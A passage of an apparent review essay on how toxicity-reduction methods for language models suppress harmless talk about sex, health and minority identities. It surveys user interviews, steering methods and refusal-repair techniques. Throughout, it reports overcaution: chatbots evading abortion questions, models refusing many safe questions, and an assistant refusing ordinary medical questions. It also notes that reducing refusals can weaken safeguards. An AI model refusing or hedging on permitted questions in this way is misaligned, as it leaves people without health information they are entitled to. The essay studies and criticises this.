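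The complaints were mainly about privacy, wrong answers and flattery. One participant called chatbots "too pro-me". Another feared that the government might use the records to track transgender people. Transgender participants were less positive than other LGBTQ+ participants (33% compared with 73%).

Refusal was not among the participants' main complaints. Some called chatbot advice generic or superficial, and a hedged answer might seem that way. But people make the same complaint about advice on many subjects, and some of these participants were explaining why they wouldn't use a chatbot rather than describing a reply they had received.

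Hobbs and colleagues' sample can't show how common any of this is, because they recruited through a paid survey site and only 13 participants were not LGBTQ+. LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, but the range of plausible differences just includes zero.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* provides more direct testimony about evasive answers, from interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 18 participants. Half of them lived in states that ban abortion. Fifteen found chatbots useful for questions about sexual and reproductive health, and one said she had learned more from a chatbot than from her doctor. Ten valued the compassionate and non-judgmental tone.

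The exception was abortion, which some participants believed chatbots avoided even where it is legal. One participant in Ohio said a chatbot would usually tell her to see a healthcare provider "because of the legality around it". Yet she had also asked Gemini when to worry about bleeding during an abortion at home, and described her symptoms in detail. Another participant wondered whether ChatGPT could explain how to induce an abortion in some states but not others. The interviewers didn't test the chatbots to check this suspicion.

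A referral to a doctor is also hard to classify. For heavy bleeding, it may be the most important part of the answer, and it is evasive only if it replaces the information the person needs. The researchers would need transcripts to tell whether it did, but the interviews relied on memory. They also recruited only people who had used chatbots for these questions, so they probably missed anyone who gave up after one useless reply.

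In both studies, people chose not to raise some subjects with chatbots. Only 12% of the LGBTQ+ participants in the survey had asked or would ask for tips before a new sexual experience, compared with an average of 39% for the other relationship questions. One participant called the idea "gross". Six of the nine women and non-binary people in states that ban abortion avoided asking chatbots about it, mainly because they feared prosecution. A woman in Tennessee wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to, because she didn't want to share that information.

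## Narrower methods and how well they work

Developers can try to spare harmless text by narrowing the direction they remove, the moments when they intervene, the training text they change or the rule they enforce. Most of these methods reduce toxicity, but researchers rarely checked how they affected talk about sex, health or minorities.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish two kinds of specificity that such a check could cover. Steering has general specificity if it leaves fluency and unrelated skills unchanged, and control specificity if it leaves unchanged the behaviours most closely related to the target. For detoxification, those behaviours include answering frankly about bodily discharge. Of the 12 earlier works on steering that they list, eight checked general specificity and two checked control specificity.

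### Removing what separates matched pairs

Uppaal and colleagues' weight edit, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), removes the main axes along which matched toxic and non-toxic sentences differ. A step called centring comes first, so that the edit spares common words and punctuation. In GPT-2 medium, they used 500 sentence pairs, removed two axes and edited the layers from the 11th up.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
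|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO with 2,000 pairs | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| ProFS with 500 pairs | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.9 | 94.9 |

The broken model in the last row has the best toxicity score because it writes nonsense, which is rarely toxic. With centring, ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did while using a quarter of the data, though it increased perplexity modestly.

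Which topics the edit leaves intact depends on how many axes it removes. In GPT-2, the first axis promotes strong swear words and the second mostly milder ones such as "damn" and "stupid". The third promotes "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth promotes "nation", "globalization" and "empire". Removing all four would also have removed some political language. Uppaal and colleagues chose the number with a statistical estimate followed by cross-validation, and warn that a poor choice can badly damage a model. They removed ten axes in the larger models.

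ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. When the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in as many as half of the pairs, the result hardly changed, whereas DPO suffered. The decomposition finds its axes from the sum

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$. Swapping the labels turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and the two minus signs cancel.

It would be easy to take this as protection against biased data, but it only helps with mistakes that reverse a pair. Go back to the toy model and suppose that 40% of the toxic sentences are about sex and none of their partners are. The difference is then $t + b$ for 40% of the pairs and $t$ for the rest. Averaging $d_i d_i^\top$ over the pairs gives

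$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose leading axis is $t + 0.5b$. The difference of means would have been $t + 0.4b$, so the decomposition picks up slightly more of the topic. Projecting out the leading axis costs a harmless sentence about sexual health 20% of its topic part. Projecting out both axes costs it everything. Reversing the labels of any of these pairs leaves all these numbers exactly as they were, because the bias lies in what the toxic sentences are about.

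The second axis in the real GPT-2 represented mild swearing, so the edit probably did less harm there than in the toy model. But the researchers tested only for general side effects, using perplexity on Wikipedia text and, for the larger models, average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which fell from 64.2% to 63.6% in Mistral.

### A separate probe for each kind of toxicity

Another way to narrow the direction is to split it into several. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, point out that a single probe learns mostly from the most common kinds of abuse. Jigsaw's Wikipedia data has 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats. So they trained one probe for each of these four categories and a fifth for toxic comments that fit none of them.

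At each step, the method subtracts whichever of the five probes is closest to the model's average activation, or nothing if the activation has a negative cosine similarity to all five. In GPT-2 Large, this cut toxicity from 0.415 to 0.089, while a single probe cut it to 0.224. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 18.8.

That perplexity figure is weak evidence about harm to sensitive subjects. When Cho and colleagues dropped the rule about negative similarity and always subtracted something, perplexity rose to 21.9. The rule evidently keeps the steering off for most of Wikipedia, so the test includes few passages where the steering is active.

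The words that the probes promote are more worrying. The first probes were quite similar to each other (the cosine similarity between insult and obscenity was 0.76), so the researchers added a penalty for similarity during training. The top words for the identity-hate probe were "gays", "homosexuals", "homophobia" and "Jews" before the penalty, and "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT" after it.

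None of these is a slur, and the penalty may have made the problem worse. An insult and an attack on gay people are both hostile. If we penalize their two probes for resembling each other, the easiest way for the probes to differ is to lose that shared hostility, which leaves the identity probe tracking the group itself. A harmless paragraph about gay life could then lie closest to that probe, and the method would make "gays" and "lesbians" less likely in the next sentence.

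Cho and colleagues present better results on identity attacks as a main benefit of using separate probes. On the prompts that Perspective API scored highest for identity attack, the output's toxicity score fell from 0.465 to 0.315 with one probe and to 0.139 with several. But Perspective API also scored the output, so a model that stopped naming groups would do well on this test. On prompts in the obscene category, which included sexually explicit and flirtatious ones, separate probes did only slightly better than a single probe (0.213 against 0.236).

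The categories themselves may account for little of the improvement. A version without the catch-all fifth probe had a toxicity of 0.274, higher than the single probe's.

### Editing only the output step

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that many methods damage a model because they suppress the parts that detect toxicity along with the parts that produce it. Their method, EigenShift, changes only the final matrix $W$, which turns the last activation into a score for each token. The activations themselves stay the same, so a probe on them would detect toxicity as well as before.

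They decompose the matrix as $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, which gives perpendicular axes $v_i$ in activation space, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. They use a classifier to label tokens as toxic or non-toxic, then compare how far activations lie along each axis just before each kind of token. They multiply $\sigma_i$ by a number $\alpha$ below 1 for the axes with the largest differences.

Written out for a single axis, the new scores are the ones that the old matrix would give to the activation

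$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)(v_i \cdot h)\,v_i.$$

EigenShift is a partial projection at the last layer, so it removes less than full projection and leaves sentences that don't use the targeted axes unchanged. But the axes come from the output matrix, and nothing ensures that this matrix separates toxicity from subjects that share its vocabulary.

The results vary a lot between models. In Falcon, the share of toxic outputs fell from 9.7% to 3.2%, and perplexity rose only from 9.0 to 9.3. In LLaMA-2, toxic outputs fell from 11.1% to 4.7%, but perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.8. That is a rise of 58%, or about 0.46 in loss per token, though Shaik and colleagues call it minimal. Subtracting the probe from GPT-2 medium raised loss by only 0.08 per token. In GPT-2 XL, the edit had almost no effect.

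The worked example for EigenShift starts with a news sentence about the alleged ringleader of a group of men. In the unedited model's continuation, the men raped a 15-year-old girl in a park. After EigenShift, they "were allegedly involved in the assault" of the girl. This removes the fact that the crime was sexual, although the paper describes the new version as a neutral alternative that preserves the meaning. The change is smaller than the one from groping to theft in the work of Duan and colleagues, but both hide the sexual nature of the crime, and in both cases the researchers counted an accurate report of a crime as toxic.

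### Protecting chosen subjects

All the methods so far try to describe toxicity more exactly. One could also list what must not change. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving an activation from $h$ to $x$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(f)\,\big(f \cdot (x-h)\big)^2\,\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over the directions of all the other concepts and $w(f)$ is the importance of each. Steering then means finding the $x$ that has the required position along the target direction and does the least damage.

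In the toy model, the shortest move that lowers a text's position along $d = t + 0.35b$ by 1 changes the hostility part by −0.89 and the topic part by −0.31. If we keep the same contaminated direction but penalize changes to the topic ten times as heavily as changes to hostility, the best move is −0.99 and −0.03, so the topic barely changes. This example leaves out the paper's condition that the activation's length stay fixed.

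This method requires someone to choose the weights. A developer could collect texts about contraception or coming out, find the directions they use and protect those directions. The default proposed by Nguyen and colleagues weights directions by how strongly ordinary text uses them. This protects common subjects best, so it probably protects sexual health less, since that is a small part of ordinary text.

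### Choosing features by hand

A sparse autoencoder allows finer-grained interventions because each of its features has its own direction. *Breaking Bad Tokens* used one with about 25,000 features for GPT-2 small and one with about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B. To find the features related to toxicity, the researchers ran a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory words through the model, noted which features activated, and discarded the irrelevant ones using automatically written descriptions. This left three to eight features per layer.

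They then subtracted the direction of a chosen feature in three different ways.

- **Constant steering** subtracts it at every token of every text.
- **Per-input steering** subtracts it at every token, but only if the feature responds somewhere in the text.
- **Per-token steering** subtracts it only at the tokens where the feature responds.

A feature counts as responding when it reaches a tenth of its highest observed value.

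Constant steering brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero at the highest strengths, but nearly everything the model wrote at strengths of 1.5 and above was incoherent. The two conditional versions kept GPT-2 more fluent but removed less toxicity. Steering worked much better on Gemma. Constant steering cut its toxicity to 0.11 at the highest strength, with about as many fluent outputs as before, and the conditional versions did nearly as well. Only per-input steering at the highest strength, in the later of the two layers tested, clearly made Gemma less fluent.

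At the steering strength where GPT-2 wrote almost nothing coherent, its scores on seven standard benchmarks barely changed, and the largest drop was about six percentage points. The researchers conclude that steering leaves the model's knowledge intact. They may be right, although GPT-2 small's scores had little room to fall. But benchmarks that don't detect the loss of coherent writing won't detect a reluctance to use words such as "vulva" either.

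Steering Gemma with a larger autoencoder, which had about 65,000 features, left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with a smaller one. The broad toxic feature had split into narrower ones, so removing one of them left the rest. Subtracting several together recovered most of the lost reduction in toxicity, but it also gave up most of the extra precision, which could have let a developer suppress an insulting use of a word and leave its other uses alone.

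The steered chat version of Gemma could still explain why racial slurs are harmful, though it censored or garbled some of the offensive words. *Breaking Bad Tokens* calls that the ideal outcome, and it may be for slurs. But garbling the sensitive word would be a fault in an answer about a sore vulva. Whether that happens depends on whether a feature found with vulgar words also responds to medical ones. The researchers warn that others could use these tools "to suppress legitimate discourse" and recommend human review.

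### When the trigger has the same bias

Conditional steering may reduce collateral suppression because it changes only text that sets off a trigger. But the trigger is itself a small toxicity classifier, and if it learned from labels that mix hostility with sex, it will go off more often on harmless talk about sex. The nearest-average rule in the toy model did this, and Siu and colleagues had a similar problem when their bias trigger went off on ordinary instructions.

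The per-input version multiplies such mistakes. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of setting off the trigger in a harmless answer about sexual health and a 0.05% chance in one about gardening, independently of the other tokens. If the answers are 200 tokens long, the method would steer 87% of those about sexual health and about 10% of those about gardening. Per-token steering would do far better, acting on only two tokens in a typical answer about sexual health, but those two are likely to be the words that make the answer specific.

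An overall error rate would hide this, so anyone testing a trigger should count its mistakes by subject.

### Repairing refusals

Some researchers try to reduce refusals in chat models that already refuse too much. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) computes a refusal vector by subtracting the average activation for 64 harmless questions from the average for 64 harmful ones. It adds or subtracts this vector only in the middle layers, where the vector promotes words such as "cannot" and "reject".

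The method appends an agreeable opening, such as "Sure", to each question and measures how the activation changes between the end of the question and the end of the opening. It adds the refusal vector if the change resembles the average change for harmful questions and subtracts it otherwise.

The share of safe questions that Llama 2 7B refused fell from 58% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 54% to 0.3% on OKTest, a similar set of harmless questions containing harmful-sounding words. The model still refused 93.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions, down from 100%. These are large improvements, but Llama 2 is a 2023 model that was known for refusing too much.

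If the check misjudges a question, SCANS makes things worse than no repair. For example, if it mistook a harmless question about anal sex for a harmful one, SCANS would add the refusal vector, and a model that might have answered would become more likely to refuse. Cao and colleagues didn't break their results down by subject. In the main tests, they counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which would miss vague answers.

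Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, repair the vector instead of deciding when to use it. They start with an ordinary refusal vector $v_A$ and adjust it until a new vector $v$ makes the following sum small:

$$\|z_v(\text{harmful}) - z_{v_A}(\text{harmful})\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_v(\text{harmless}) - z_0(\text{harmless})\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the activation at a later layer after adding the vector in the subscript at an earlier layer, and $z_0$ is the activation without steering. The new vector should have the same effect as the old one on harmful prompts and no effect on harmless ones. Since it shifts every activation by the same amount, this can work only if the later layers respond differently to the shift depending on the prompt.

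| Model | Harmless prompts answered in full | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| with refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| with OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| with refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| with OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

In Qwen, OPIUM more than recovered the lost answers but kept only about a quarter of the safety that the refusal vector had added. In Llama, it recovered less than half of the lost answers and kept half of the added safety. Goyal and Daumé found that repairing over-refusal can also make a model easier to misuse in ways that ordinary tests miss.

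OPIUM could be applied to toxicity by putting abusive prompts in the first term and frank questions about sex, health and gay life in the second. The goal would be a vector that reduces hostility without affecting answers to the frank questions, which is what a careful developer would want. Aravindan and colleagues needed only 32 prompts of each kind for a related experiment on preserving safety, so this wouldn't take much data. They caution that the method may fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are entangled in meaning. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* is more encouraging about a related problem. It reports that the part of a steering vector that weakens a model's safeguards adds little to the intended effect, so it can be removed with little loss of that effect. It is not yet known whether hostility can be separated as easily from talk of sex.

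### Rewriting the training text

Filtering removes a page's subject matter along with its toxic language. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrite toxic text instead, so a hateful sentence about gay people might become an inoffensive one on the same subject. In principle, this also supplies the kind of harmless examples whose absence caused errors in the early Wikipedia classifiers.

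A Qwen model with three billion parameters rewrote sentences from a hate-speech dataset while a smaller model, trained on the hateful originals, ran alongside it. At each step, the method lowered the scores of the tokens to which the smaller model gave the highest probability relative to the Qwen model. It sampled several rewrites and kept the one that best combined a low score from the Detoxify classifier with a meaning close to the original.

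They then fine-tuned older models, including GPT2-XL, on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best competing methods lowered it only to 0.42. On prompts about disability, which the rewritten texts didn't cover, it fell less, from 0.40 to 0.19, but ended almost as low.

The writing became worse. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 in GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 in LLaMA2-7B. Variety also dropped, with the proportion of distinct word pairs in GPT2-XL's output falling from 0.43 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the output can become more conservative and formulaic.

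It is also unclear how often the rewriting preserves the subject of the text. A small model trained on hate speech will favour the names of the groups it targets, so the procedure may suppress "Muslim" along with the insult. Detoxify then helps to choose the final rewrite, and one that avoids the word may score as less toxic, although the similarity score favours rewrites closer to the original. Counting identity words before and after rewriting would show how often they are lost. The researchers found that the vocabulary shrank slightly, which they attributed to the loss of toxic words and non-standard spellings, some of which could be African American English.

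Some sentences should perhaps be dropped instead of reworded. A faithful rewrite of "all immigrants are criminals" would express the same prejudice politely, and a toxicity classifier would pass it.

### Written rules and personal settings

A developer can also narrow the definition of what to suppress, since classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy. Getting a classifier to follow the policy is harder than writing it. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs, its scores for posts with reclaimed slurs fell, but its scores for derogatory posts also fell, by half as much.

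The large developers also publish rules for their assistants, and on paper these are fairly narrow. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec barred its models from writing erotica except in scientific, historical, news and creative contexts. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats needless caveats and refusals over unlikely harms as failures. These rules depend on the purpose of a text, which a fixed direction can't take into account. But they only describe what a company intends. Claude Fable 5 came out under that constitution and still refused many ordinary medical questions, probably because a separate filter blocked them.

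People also differ in what they want to read. Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis, adjusts toxicity to the user and gives the case of a patient who needs explicit words for body parts or pain. It infers which of six Perspective API categories each person dislikes most from how they rated earlier chatbot replies. While Llama 3.1 8B writes, the same model also runs under two extra instructions, one to be careful and respectful and the other to be hostile in the way that this user dislikes. The token scores become

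$$z' = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{careful}} - z_{\text{hostile}}).$$

The method compares the two instructions on the same question at every token, a little like a matched pair. If the careful and hostile versions are equally likely to write "vagina", the difference is zero and the word's score doesn't change. If the careful version is more likely to use a euphemism, the method amplifies that difference. With $\alpha = 2.2$, a gap of 0.5 between the two scores would divide the word's odds by three.

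At that strength, the model's answers had six Perspective scores that were on average 12.65% closer to those of answers users had accepted, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1%. At the weakest setting, their scores were 8.65% further away. Trache suggests that weak steering can't overcome the model's habits, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. The thesis didn't test the medical case, and none of the six categories covers sexual explicitness.

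The method also assigns a most-disliked category to every user, even those who mind none of the categories. Letting people choose would be simpler. Anthropic's constitution partly does this by allowing users to ask the model to use crude language, or to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles and show no signs of risk.

### The case for a blunt method

Plain subtraction of one vector takes only a set of labelled comments and a few lines of code, and it adds almost no computation when the model runs. It also doesn't depend on a trigger that an unusual insult could slip past or a list of categories that could leave something out. Narrow methods can miss things, as the finer autoencoder did with Gemma.

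Blunt methods also err towards caution, which is right for some products. A company that makes a talking toy loses little if the toy can't discuss discharge, but a single obscene reply could put the company out of business. The argument for caution is much weaker for a general assistant that people consult because they have nobody else to ask. In that case, caution mostly harms people with questions about sex, their bodies or their identity.

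A simple method can also be narrow. Yang and colleagues built a direction from five swear words and five friendly words, and it reduced toxicity at least three-quarters as much as the trained probe did. A developer short of time could start with this direction and add more only if the model still produced abuse.

Only the experiment on written policies in the table has separate results for harmless text about sex, health, bodies or minority identities, and it tested a classifier rather than a model that generates text.

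| Method | What it narrows | Evidence | Untested risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS | The direction, using matched pairs | GPT-2 medium: toxicity from 48.0 to 26.8, perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5 | Removes any subject that is more common on the toxic side of the pairs |
| Category-specific probes | The direction, by kind of abuse | GPT-2 Large: toxicity from 0.415 to 0.089 | The identity-hate probe suppresses the names of groups |
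| EigenShift | The layer, by editing only the output step | LLaMA-2: toxic outputs from 11.1% to 4.7%, perplexity up 58% | Blurs accurate accounts of sexual violence |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | The features | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity down to 0.11, still mostly as fluent; GPT-2 small incoherent at high strength | Features found with vulgar words also respond to medical ones |
| Conditional steering | The moment | GPT-2 small: more fluent than under constant steering, but more toxic | The trigger goes off more often on harmless talk about sex or minorities |
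| SCANS | Refusals, by checking each question | Llama 2 7B: refusals of safe questions from 58% to 9.2% | Pushes a misjudged question towards refusal |
| OPIUM | The side effects of a vector | Qwen2.5 7B: full answers to harmless prompts from 38.4% to 61.3%, with much of the added safety lost | Fails if hostility and subject are entangled |
| Rewriting training text | The change to the data | GPT2-XL: chance of a toxic continuation from 0.54 to 0.18, less varied writing | Rewrites drop group names or dialect |
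| Written policies | The definition | ShieldGemma: an exception for reclaimed slurs lowered scores by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones | Exceptions for sexual health loosen the rule for abuse too |
| Personalised levels | The user | Llama 3.1 8B: toxicity scores 12.65% closer to those of accepted answers | A polite style replaces plain medical words |
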